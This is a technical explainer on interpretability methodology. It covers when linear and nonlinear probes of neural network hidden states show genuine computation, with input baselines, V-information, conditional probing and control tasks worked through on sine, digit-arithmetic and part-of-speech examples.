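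Identifying other features took several units. For the phrase "social security", they found three units in one layer that respond to the phrase but mostly not to either word without the other. Each unit also responds to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, so no single unit identifies the phrase. But the unrelated phrases differ from unit to unit. Only "social security" activates all three together, and the sum of their activations separates it almost perfectly from everything else observed. This is an example of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each feature.

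However, a score that rises with k does not prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a feature for living female football players. If a network had separate units for being alive, being female and playing football, a 3-sparse probe would succeed where a 1-sparse probe fails, even though each unit has a single clear meaning. A high score at k = 1 also does not prove that a unit is dedicated to the feature. One unit identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 penalizes both false positives and misses), but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negative examples to affect the score.

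Sparse probes also tend to leave out neurons that duplicate ones already chosen, so the selected neurons may be only some of those that carry the target. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying the selected neurons more closely after each result. They studied only yes-or-no and categorical features, and were not confident that their findings would extend to continuous quantities such as the sines.

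## Why must the target have no linear relation to the inputs?

The sine experiment is persuasive because no weighted sum of the inputs closely approximates sin(10xₙ). If one did, a probe could have recovered the value from any state that still held the raw inputs, and a network that computed no sines would have passed the test. Wu and colleagues note in a footnote that a linear probe is informative only if the target has "no pre-existing linear relationship" to the inputs. A few lines of algebra show why, and when researchers can relax this requirement.

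### The proof

Collect all the inputs into one vector X, and let z be the target. Suppose that a hidden state is only a linear function of the inputs, with some matrix A and constant vector c:

h = AX + c

A probe with weights w and constant w₀ then estimates the target as

w·h + w₀ = (Aᵀw)·X + (w·c + w₀)

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the inputs, with weights Aᵀw. Any estimate that a probe can make from h, some probe can also make from X, so the best probe on X does at least as well:

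R²(h → z) ≤ R²(X → z)

The score on the right is the *input baseline*. If it is zero, no linear function of the inputs can score above zero. An R² clearly above chance for a probe on h then means the network applied a nonlinear function somewhere between the inputs and h. In the sine experiment, a probe reaches about 0.003 by chance.

The nonlinear step could be in a feedforward block, the attention weights or the normalisation. The same algebra applies between any two layers, but the comparison must include every position at the lower layer, because attention can copy a readable value from one position to another.

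The inequality can't be used to interpret low scores, which the modular-division network also produced while solving its task. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes another case, in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes did.

### When the baseline is not zero

A baseline of zero is convenient but not strictly necessary, since any excess over the baseline also requires a nonlinear step. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert a number N to base B and report the digit that counts multiples of B to the power D. The answer is N/Bᴰ, rounded down, modulo B. They probed for the intermediate results and also regressed each one directly on N, B and D:

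| Target | R² from N, B and D | Best R² from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| N/Bᴰ, before or after rounding down | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| The answer | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The raw numbers explain up to half of the variance, so an R² of 0.5 for the quotient would have meant nothing. The actual scores are far higher. (The networks receive the numbers as separate digits, which call for a richer baseline than this one.)

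A probe can score almost perfectly on a quantity that is one of the network's inputs. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) probed a transformer trained on telescope data. The network's inputs include a galaxy's brightness in three colour bands, and probes at the last layer recovered these values with an R² of at least 0.95.

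The baseline must be the best score a linear probe can get from all the inputs. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts, before a language model has written any code, whether the code will pass its tests. The probe scores 0.881 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and prompt length alone scores 0.657. Prompt length therefore doesn't fully explain the probe's score, but the words in the prompt still might, since they could reveal a hard task without any computation by the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts as evidence only the margin by which a probe beats the strongest of several baselines, including a classifier trained on the words of the prompt.

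### The sine of a normal variable

For the sine task, the baseline can be worked out exactly. Let x be a standard normal variable and let the target be sin(bx), where b sets how fast the sine oscillates. The mean of the target is zero by symmetry. For the covariance, integration by parts gives E[x·g(x)] = E[g′(x)] for any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast. Taking g(x) = sin(bx), and using the standard result that E[cos(tx)] = exp(−t²/2),

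Cov(x, sin(bx)) = b · E[cos(bx)] = b · exp(−b²/2)

The variance follows from the identity sin²(bx) = (1 − cos(2bx))/2:

Var(sin(bx)) = (1 − exp(−2b²))/2

Since x has a variance of 1, the correlation is

ρ = √2 · b · exp(−b²/2) / √(1 − exp(−2b²))

Its square is the input baseline, which simplifies to b²/sinh(b²), where sinh(t) is (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)/2.

| b | Correlation of x with sin(bx) | Input baseline R² |
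|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 3·10⁻²¹ | 7·10⁻⁴² |

At b = 1, about 88% of the values of x lie between −π/2 and π/2, where the sine rises steadily, so a straight line fits it well. At b = 10, the sine completes several full waves over the same range, and each stretch where it rises is next to one where it falls.

With b = 1, the experiment would have been almost useless. A probe at layer 0 would have recovered sin(xₙ) with an R² of 0.85, before the network had computed anything. After layer 2, the state at position n contains many of the earlier raw inputs, and a clean copy of xₙ₋₁ would have given an R² of 0.85 for sin(xₙ₋₁), far more than the 0.1 expected from a network that computed the sines and stored their sum. A network that followed the brute-force algorithm, or merely copied its inputs, would therefore have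 appeared to hold every sine separately.

The choice of b = 10 is well above what the condition requires. At b = 4 the baseline is already about 4·10⁻⁶, far below what chance alone produces with 50,000 sequences. The baseline depends on b multiplied by the standard deviation of x. If the inputs had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, sin(10x) would be as easy to predict as sin(x) is in the table, with a baseline of 0.85. A researcher therefore has to calculate the baseline for the inputs used in the probing experiment. Similarly, the square of a number has no correlation with the number if the inputs are symmetric around zero, but if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the baseline is 0.94.

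A zero baseline also doesn't identify which nonlinear function the network computed. If a network computed sin(9xₙ), a probe for sin(10xₙ) would still reach an R² of

exp(−(10 − 9)²) ≈ 0.37

because two waves of similar frequency stay roughly in step where most of the data lie. Only a score close to 1 shows that the state determines the target itself.

Wu and colleagues derive the correlation in two lemmas, each of which contains a mistake. Lemma 14 gives the variance as 1/2 − exp(2b²)/2, which is negative for every b except 0; the exponent should be −2b². Lemma 15 gives the correlation as

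2b · exp(3b²/2) / (exp(2b²) − 1)

This formula has the correct variance for the sine but divides the covariance by that variance instead of by its square root. At b = 1 it gives 1.40, which is impossible for a correlation. At b = 10 it gives 4·10⁻²¹ instead of 3·10⁻²¹. Wu and colleagues needed only the claim that the correlation is below 10⁻²⁰, which is true.

### From one input to all of them

The calculation so far covers only xₙ, but the hidden state at position n can draw on every input up to n. A full sequence has 64 numbers and 64 switches. The general formula for R² from the previous section applies here too, with inputs in place of neurons:

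R² = ρᵀ C⁻¹ ρ

If the target has exactly zero correlation with every input, R² is zero, whatever the correlations C among the inputs. If the correlations with the target are only small, R² can still be high, as in the earlier example of the neurons holding z + 10u and u.

The sine task avoids this danger because its inputs are mutually independent, so C is the identity matrix and R² is the sum of the squared correlations. The sine of xₙ is independent of every other input, so the only nonzero term is the 7·10⁻⁴² from xₙ itself.

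Suppose the switch at position n were not independent of xₙ but turned on whenever sin(10xₙ) was positive. The correlation between xₙ and sin(10xₙ) would still be tiny, but the switch alone would predict sin(10xₙ) with an R² of 8/π², or about 0.81. A probe at layer 0 would then look successful, and checking only the x values would not reveal why.

### Usable information

Even with zero correlation, x and sin(10x) are dependent, because sin(10x) can be computed from x. The condition concerns what a particular kind of predictor can do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a general way to express this.

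They start from a *predictive family* V, the set of prediction rules that an observer may use. Each rule f takes either an observation x or nothing at all, written ∅, and returns a probability distribution over the possible values of y. The family must allow the observer to ignore x: for any distribution that one of its rules can return, it must also contain a rule that always returns that distribution. The uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen X is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the family achieves:

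H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)], over all f in V

H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for an observer who sees nothing. The *V-information* from X to Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. To get linear regression, let each rule return a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2, centred on a linear function of x. The surprise −log f[x](y) is then the squared error plus a constant. The constant cancels in the subtraction, leaving the variance of Y minus the mean squared error of the best linear fit, so that for a single-number target

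I_V(X → Y) = R² · Var(Y)

At b = 10 the sine has a variance of 1/2, so the linear V-information about it can be at most 0.5. The inputs provide about 4·10⁻⁴², while a hidden state from which a probe can recover the sine perfectly provides 0.5. The mutual information between xₙ and its sine is infinite, because xₙ exactly determines the sine, which is continuous. The inputs must have almost no linear V-information about the target, so that a successful probe shows that the network created some.

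Mutual information cannot show that a computation has made a property easier to extract, because under the data processing inequality, processing an input never adds mutual information. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. If every sentence is replaced with its own arbitrary integer, the integers have as much mutual information with any property of the sentences as BERT's hidden states do. BERT's states are more useful because BERT has already partly extracted the property, and V-information does reflect this. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with encrypted messages, from which an observer with unlimited computing power could learn everything that the plain text contains. For an ordinary text classifier, the messages have almost no V-information about their subject until they are decrypted.

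The proof at the start of this section shows that a linear map cannot create linearly usable information. This is the part of the data processing inequality that still holds for linear predictors. The proof also explains why the baseline must come from the same family as the probe. If the probe were a small neural network, the baseline would have to be the same kind of network fitted to the inputs. That baseline could predict sin(10x) well, leaving little room for the probe on the hidden states to score higher.

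A target that is independent of the inputs would also be useless. A hidden state is a function of the inputs, so no layer could carry any information about such a target. Xu and colleagues prove that V-information is zero for every family of predictors when the variables are independent. A good experiment needs a target that the inputs determine, but not through a weighted sum.

### The argument from difficulty

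For many interesting targets, nobody can write down the correlation with the inputs, but a related argument relies on how hard the target is to compute. Suppose a language model reads a large number n that is the product of two primes, and a linear probe on its hidden states reliably gives the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by 3. Nobody knows a way to find this remainder for large n that is much easier than factoring n. The probe only adds up numbers with fixed weights, so the network must have done nearly all the computation, though the probe might have done the last step.

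The network might represent p in a form that lets a linear probe read the remainder, without representing the remainder separately. A zero baseline shows only that the network took at least one nonlinear step, which is not enough to support the conclusion about effort. The amount of computation can vary widely, since a single feedforward block can approximate a sine, while factoring a large number takes a long computation.

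The argument assumes that the problem is hard, which is widely believed but unproved for factoring, and that the probe's accuracy comes from solving the problem rather than from an easier quantity that correlates with the answer. The second assumption is fairly safe for the remainder of p when divided by 3. Primes other than 3 leave a remainder of 1 or 2 about equally often, and the remainder of n shows only whether p and q have the same remainder, so a guess is right about half the time. The assumption is less safe for the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Light, valuable items usually belong to the solution, so a probe could be right about most items even if the network had only compared each item's value with its weight.

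*An experiment on hidden cognition* shows how much depends on this second assumption. The experimenter gave Llama 3 8B prompts that began with nine details about a user, such as gender, education and employment. A branching rule based on seven of these details determined whether the model should include the word "surprise" in its answer. The rule was meant to be so intricate that a probe could hardly predict its outcome unless the model had evaluated it. Yet before the model was trained on the task, the best probe was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Women met the rule more often than men, and the stated proportions imply that predicting from gender alone would be right 65% of the time.

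After training, the probe was 100% accurate from layer 13, and no weighted sum of the details could achieve that. Under the rule, an employed man qualifies if he has a doctorate, and an unemployed man qualifies if he is married. Consider four men who are otherwise identical:

| Employed | Doctorate | Married | Meets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | no |
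| no | yes | no | no |

The two men who qualify have one job, one doctorate and one marriage between them, and so do the two who don't qualify. If each man is scored by a weighted sum of these three features, the scores add up to the same total for each pair. No weighted sum can therefore put both qualifying men above a threshold and both of the others below it, so classifying all four men correctly requires a nonlinear step.

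The experimenter then trained the model to stop using the word. It stopped after about 200 examples, but probes could still predict the rule's outcome with about 90% accuracy at that point and about 85% after 10,000 examples. These intermediate scores were hard to interpret, and the experimenter concluded that meaningless, made-up features would have given a cleaner baseline. Fitting a linear classifier directly to the seven details would also have shown how much of the 85% accuracy required the model to compute anything.

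Even with a baseline of zero, the network may not have learned the nonlinear step. Alain and Bengio probed a small classifier of handwritten digits before training it. The random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%, and most of the improvement came from the first step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network may not use the result either, as the leftover sin(10xₙ) in the last layer of the sine networks shows.

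## What if the inputs are words or digits, or the target is already readable?

Each input in the sine task is a real number, which enters the hidden state along a single direction, so very few functions of it are linear. Language models read *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words, digits or whole numbers from a fixed vocabulary. A linear probe can extract far more from a token than from a real number. This makes it much harder to meet Wu and colleagues' condition that the inputs have no linear relation to the target.

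### A single token

The simplest way to write a token as a vector is a *one-hot code*, which has a 1 in the token's own entry and a 0 in the entry for every other vocabulary item. The network looks up the token's *embedding* in a learned table, and this vector, sometimes with a position vector added, is the layer 0 state. The lookup is a linear function of the one-hot code.

Write 1[t = v] for the entry that belongs to item v. Then any function f of a token t equals

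f(t) = Σᵥ f(v) · 1[t = v]

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries, with the values f(v) as weights. So every function of a single token is linear in its one-hot code, and the input baseline has an R² of 1 for any such target. If numbers like 613 are single tokens, then whether a number is prime is a linear function of the input, and so is the sine of ten times the number.

Embeddings have fewer entries than one-hot codes, which limits what a probe can read from them. With 1,000 number tokens and random embeddings of 128 dimensions, the best probe for an arbitrary function of the number has an R² of about 0.13, the ratio of dimensions to tokens. With 1,000 dimensions or more, the embeddings are almost certainly linearly independent, and a probe can fit any function perfectly.

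Such a probe may only have memorised an answer for each token. Researchers can rule this out by testing it on held-out numbers, but trained embeddings often pass that test too. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on ordinary text, with one token for each integer from 0 to 999. They fitted linear classifiers to the embedding table to predict a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifiers scored 96 for division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. When an LSTM, an older type of network, was trained on the same text, classifiers fitted to its embeddings scored at chance. The baseline for a property such as parity therefore has to come from the network under study.

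These remainders also help a probe predict other targets, such as whether a number is prime. Nearly all primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A probe that labeled every number below 1,000 with one of these endings as prime would correctly classify 99% of the primes and 72% of the other numbers, without testing divisibility by 3 or 7.

A probe can even recover the exact integer from its embedding. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) did this with near-perfect accuracy in most of the models they tested, which had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Their best probe matched a linear projection of the embedding against fixed sine and cosine codes for the integers, so it could recover integers that were not in its training data. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings.

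### Several tokens

With two or more tokens, some targets are no longer linear in the inputs. A weighted sum of the one-hot codes of tokens t₁ to tₖ always has the form

c + f₁(t₁) + f₂(t₂) + … + fₖ(tₖ)

Each token can contribute any function of itself, but no term depends on two tokens at once. The best fit of this form is the *additive part* of the target. If the tokens are independent, the best fᵢ is the amount by which knowing tᵢ changes the expected value of the target, and the input baseline is

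R²(inputs → z) = Σᵢ Var(E[z | tᵢ]) / Var(z)

Let a and b be two fair, independent bits. Their AND is 1 only when both are 1, so its mean is 1/4 and its variance is 3/16. Given a, the expected value of the AND is either 0 or 1/2, and the variance of that expected value is 1/16. The same holds for b, so the baseline is (2/16)/(3/16) = 2/3. Their XOR is 1 when the bits differ. Its expected value is 1/2 given either bit alone, so its additive part is constant and its baseline is 0.

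| a | b | AND | Best additive fit to AND | XOR | Best additive fit to XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Accuracy has different baselines from R². Thresholding the additive fit at 1/2 classifies AND perfectly. No weighted sum of a and b separates the two values of XOR, but the rule "answer 1 if a + b is at least 1/2" is right in three of the four rows. A linear classifier can therefore reach 75% accuracy on XOR from a state that only holds copies of a and b, even though the R² is 0 and guessing is right only half the time.

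The baseline has to use the same measure as the probe. A researcher who calculated an R² of 0 for XOR and assumed the accuracy to beat was 50% could mistake 75% for evidence of computation, even though a linear classifier on the inputs can reach 75%. For AND, an R² of 0.9 would show that the network had taken a nonlinear step, but an accuracy of 100% would not, because a linear classifier on the inputs can already reach it.

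Researchers usually fit the classifier by cross-entropy, which complicates this further. If the four combinations of bits are equally common, the best fit for XOR assigns a probability of 1/2 to each. In a real sample, some combinations will be slightly over-represented, which shifts the fit a little. When the imbalances are small, the classifier gets exactly the over-represented combinations right. There may be one, two or three of these, so its accuracy on new data can be 25%, 50% or 75% by chance.

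Different kinds of linear probe can also give different results on the same states. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear classifier recovered the digits of a model's answer well, but a linear regression rounded to the nearest integer did poorly. A regression on the inputs would therefore be the wrong baseline for that classifier.

### Adding digits

The sum of two digits is additive by definition, so its input baseline is 1. The last digit of the sum, (a + b) modulo 10, has a baseline of 0 if the two digits are independent and uniform from 0 to 9, because knowing only one of them leaves every last digit equally likely. The baseline is also 0 for addition modulo any number p, including XOR (p = 2), when the inputs are independent and uniform from 0 to p − 1.

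The carry, which is 1 when a + b is at least 10, lies in between. Its expected value given a is a/10, so the formula gives a baseline of 2/3. This baseline is the same in every base, including base 2, where the carry is a AND b.

A probe can also name the sum as one of 19 categories, even though a softmax classifier has no built-in notion of numerical order. Suppose the hidden state holds s = a + b along one direction, and the probe gives category k the score

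k·s − k²/2 = s²/2 − (s − k)²/2

The left-hand side is linear in s, so a linear probe can compute it. On the right, s²/2 is the same for every category, so the score is highest for the k closest to s, which is k = s. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant brings the probability of the correct category arbitrarily close to 1.

A linear probe can recover the sum of two digits with perfect accuracy from an attention head that only averages its inputs. If the head attends equally to digits a and b, it applies the same linear map to their embeddings and outputs the average. If a digit's value is linearly readable from its mapped embedding, then (a + b)/2 is linearly readable from the average, and so is a + b. The head would average two colour words in the same way, so this operation is not specific to digits.

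A linear classifier can also pick out the product of two digits from 1 to 9, using scores built in the same way from logarithms, because the log of the product is log a + log b. It can identify the last digit of the sum in 75% of cases by assigning its ten categories to the ten sums from 4 to 13, which all end in different digits.

| Target, for two random digits | R² from the inputs | Best linear classifier on the inputs | Always guessing the commonest value |
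|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 100% | 10% |
| Product (digits 1 to 9) | 0.88 | 100% | 5% |
| Carry | 0.67 | 100% | 55% |
| Last digit of the sum | 0 | at least 75% | 10% |

Copies of the inputs can appear far from where they entered. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) took many word problems, made ten versions of each that differed only in the last digit of one number, and recorded the state at the last token of the prompt. After subtracting the average over the ten versions, a linear probe identified the digit 92–97% of the time in Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its layers repeatedly. The probe was even more accurate at identifying a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. Without the subtraction, a probe identified the digit only 15–23% of the time, so a probe can fail to find inputs that are present at a position. Merin calls the same probe's score on one-hot codes of the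 inputs the *copy ceiling*, and counts only what exceeds it.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports probes on language models that add three long numbers. The sum of one column's digits modulo 10 becomes readable abruptly at layer 24. If the digits are uniform, this target has no additive part, but a linear classifier given copies of the three digits could still predict it at least 67% of the time, because the sums from 9 to 18 each end in a different digit and cover 670 of the 1,000 combinations. Attention could therefore produce a large jump in probe accuracy just by gathering the digits. Only accuracy above what a linear classifier can reach on the digits themselves would show a nonlinear computation. The same caution applies to the carry into the column, because a classifier can read much of it from a gathered sum.

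### Choosing other inputs or another target

The cleanest way to deal with a high baseline is to design the experiment so that it doesn't arise. For a network that multiplies, a researcher can use signed numbers from −9 to 9 instead of positive digits. The expected product given either factor is then 0, so the product has no additive part.

For AND, no useful choice of inputs removes the correlation with a. The covariance of AND and a is P(a = 1, b = 1) · P(a = 0), which is zero only if AND is always 0 or a is always 1. The researcher has to change the target, for example from AND to XOR or from a sum to its last digit. Merin uses remainders modulo 5 rather than last digits. The numbers a + b and a − b are always both even or both odd, so a state that held only the last digit of a − b would still reveal whether a + b is even. Modulo 5, a + b and a − b are independent if the digits are uniform.

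A network may process the new inputs differently if they are unlike its training data, so the result may not apply to its normal behaviour. Changing the target also changes the claim, since a network could compute the last digit of a sum without representing the whole sum. A modular target also doesn't guarantee a low baseline. If both digits are below 5, their sum is below 10, so its last digit is the sum itself.

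### Fitting the same probe at layer 0

When the baseline is too hard to calculate, a researcher can measure it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, trained transformers on sequences that alternate between a vector xᵢ of 20 random numbers and a label

yᵢ = w · Φ(xᵢ) + noise

Here Φ is a small network with fixed random weights, and w changes from one sequence to the next. The best way for a transformer to predict the next label is to compute Φ(xᵢ) and then estimate w by linear regression.

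To see whether the transformers did so, Guo and colleagues probed all 12 layers for Φ(xᵢ). As a control, they fitted the same kind of probe to the raw xᵢ and plotted its error as layer 0. The control matters because Φ has a large linear component. Its units leave positive numbers unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.01. For a normally distributed input, a straight line explains 74% of the variance in a unit's output.

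The probe's error fell over the first few layers, and took longer to fall when Φ had more layers. Φ(xᵢ) became readable at a later layer at the position of the label yᵢ than at the position of xᵢ, which suggests that the transformer computed it at xᵢ and copied it to yᵢ. Guo and colleagues used the raw xᵢ as the control for both positions. The layer 0 state at the label's position does not contain xᵢ, so it would have been too weak a baseline there.

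Like any input baseline, a layer 0 baseline has to cover every position that attention could have copied from. For a long prompt, the probe may need many thousands of weights, and if there is too little data to fit them, the baseline will be too low.

### Measuring what the inputs leave unexplained

Another option is to subtract the linear part from the target. The researcher regresses z on the inputs and fits the probe to the remainder, r = z − ẑ. No linear function of the inputs can predict r at all, so its R² baseline is zero by construction. Subtracting the additive fit from AND gives

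r = 1/4 − XOR/2

A probe for the remainder of AND is thus also a probe for XOR. So is a probe for the remainder of OR, which is the negative of AND's remainder. A perfect score therefore shows that the network combined the two bits nonlinearly, but not whether it computed AND, OR or XOR.

A researcher who prefers to keep the original target can report the *gain*, the share of the remaining variance that the hidden state accounts for:

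gain = (R²_hidden − R²_input) / (1 − R²_input)

For the quotient N/Bᴰ in the base-conversion experiment of Darade and Thorat, the gain is (0.96 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.92. This figure is only as reliable as the baseline. If a regression on the separate digits explained 0.80 of the variance, the gain would fall to 0.80. For a property of a single token, the one-hot baseline is 1, which leaves no variance to explain, so the gain is undefined.

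The gain is also reliable only if the hidden state still contains the linear part. Suppose a layer discards a and b and keeps only their XOR. A probe for AND on this state has an R² of 1/3, which is below the baseline of 2/3, so the gain is −1. Yet the layer has computed the part of AND that a linear probe on the inputs misses.

### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues designed *conditional probing* to solve this problem. They fit two probes. The first receives the baseline B, such as the inputs, together with a vector of zeros. The second receives B together with the hidden state h. The result is the difference in performance:

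Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Because the second probe also has B, the hidden state only needs to supply what B lacks. In the XOR example, a and b together with their XOR determine AND linearly:

AND = (a + b − XOR)/2

The second probe's R² is therefore 1, and the difference is 1/3, all of the variance that the inputs leave unexplained. If performance is the negative of the cross-entropy, the difference estimates a conditional form of V-information, the information that linear predictors can use:

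I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

This quantity is never negative, because a probe can always set the weight on h to zero. But an estimate on held-out data can fall below zero if the larger probe overfits.

Conditional probing also works better than probing for the remainder r when a state mixes old and new information. If the only relevant neuron holds r + 10a, a probe on the state alone can barely read r. A conditional probe also receives a from the baseline, so it can subtract 10a to recover r.

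Hewitt and colleagues tried conditional probing on ELMo, a language model with two recurrent layers above its word embeddings, using each word's embedding as the baseline. When they subtracted the baseline's score, the first layer appeared to add 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second layer 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline between layers came from the second layer losing information that the embedding already contained. In the transformer RoBERTa, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the part missing from the embeddings persists much deeper. For sentiment and for the names of people and places, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

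These results show that the representations contain information from context, but not necessarily that the model computed anything from it. A word that follows "the" is more likely to be a noun, and that change in likelihood is a linear function of the preceding token. Attention could therefore add part-of-speech information by copying the preceding token, and a baseline that uses only the word's own embedding would not account for this.

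Even when B includes every input, a positive result may reflect indiscriminate mixing of those inputs. Merin probed the language model Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote the sum or difference of two digits, a and b. Linear probes recovered a + b and a − b almost perfectly, but they did the same for four random functions of the two digits. As with single tokens, the number of possible inputs is small. There are at most 100 pairs of digits, and if a layer gives each pair its own direction, every function of the pair is linear in the state, so a probe for the sum succeeds whether or not the network uses the sum.

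To separate the needed function from the others, Merin compared word problems that differ in one operation. Half ask for a + b − c and half for a − b − c, and the model never writes the first step. Merin took the states of Ouro-1.4B just before the last digit of the answer, removed everything that copies of the inputs and the answer could explain, and measured how much of the remaining variance each candidate accounted for:

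| Problems | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Sum needed | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Difference needed | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed function has the larger share of variance in both rows, by 0.45 percentage points on average. This lead is 0.63 of the function's own average share, whereas the ratio never exceeded 0.19 in 420 simulations of states that only mixed the inputs. So the model's states follow the operation, but only in a tiny part of their variance. The comparison doesn't show how the model computed the value. It might have formed a + b and then subtracted c, or formed the answer some other way and added c back. Both routes give the same value on last digits.

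## Could the probe be computing the target itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so its score depends on what it learned from labelled examples as well as on the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

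Nonlinear probes are the most likely to compute the target themselves. In the sine task, the layer 0 state contains xₙ. A probe with one hidden layer of 512 units has the same form as the feedforward block that computes sin(10xₙ), so it could learn to compute the sine from xₙ and score well at layer 0, before the network has computed it. A linear probe cannot do this with a real-valued input, but when the inputs are words or digits, even a linear probe can memorise answers if the states have enough dimensions.

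### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang measured this capacity with *control tasks*, which a probe can solve only by memorising. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They built the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word, using the tag frequencies of the real data.
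3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states to predict the random tags, and test it on other sentences.

The control task gives each word a random tag, so learning one word's tag doesn't help the probe predict another's. The probe has to recognise each word from the hidden state and store its tag in the probe's own weights. Its accuracy can't exceed the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

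Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer above the word embeddings in ELMo, training them on 39,832 sentences:

| Part-of-speech probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
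| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, and the probe with one large hidden layer has over a million. The extra weights add 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The larger probe could therefore have memorised most of the real tags, though this doesn't prove that it did. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units removes much of that capacity and barely lowers accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it did not help. It lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

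The other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In the control version, each word is randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links and 93.0% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the states of two words, found 89.0% and 82.4%. Hewitt and Liang accepted that the larger probe may be worth using here, since a bilinear function may be unable to extract some grammatical information.

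### Which layer knows more grammar?

Several earlier studies had found that parts of speech were easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with a linear probe and added an untrained recurrent network that processed ELMo's trained word embeddings:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
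| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are the most accurate, and probes on layer 2 are barely more accurate than those on the untrained network, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that probes there use it as a shortcut for predicting part of speech.

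The suggestion is plausible, but the change in selectivity comes almost entirely from accuracy on the random tags, which measures how easily a probe can identify the word. A layer could lose word identity without representing grammar any better. The figures therefore weaken the case that layer 1 represents grammar better because probes are more accurate on it, but they don't show that it represents grammar worse. Hewitt and Liang call the reversal consistent across all probes, but there is an exception. For grammatical links, their bilinear probe was more accurate and slightly more selective on layer 1.

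### Do random labels isolate the probe?

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, objected to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If that were true, they argued, the score should not depend on the network. They tested two ordinary probes on GPT-2, along with a method that has no separate probe. It places 200 trainable vectors before the sentence and lets GPT-2 itself produce the tag. They then repeated the test after resetting GPT-2's weights to random values:

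| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.8% | 35.8% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Prompting | 74.5% | 7.7% |

All three scores fall, so they depend on the network. The two kinds of control also point to different methods as the one that learns most by itself. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8, which suggests it learns the most. But on the reset network it identifies only 13% of the real tags, about the same as always guessing the most common tag, while the probe with hidden layers identifies 48%.

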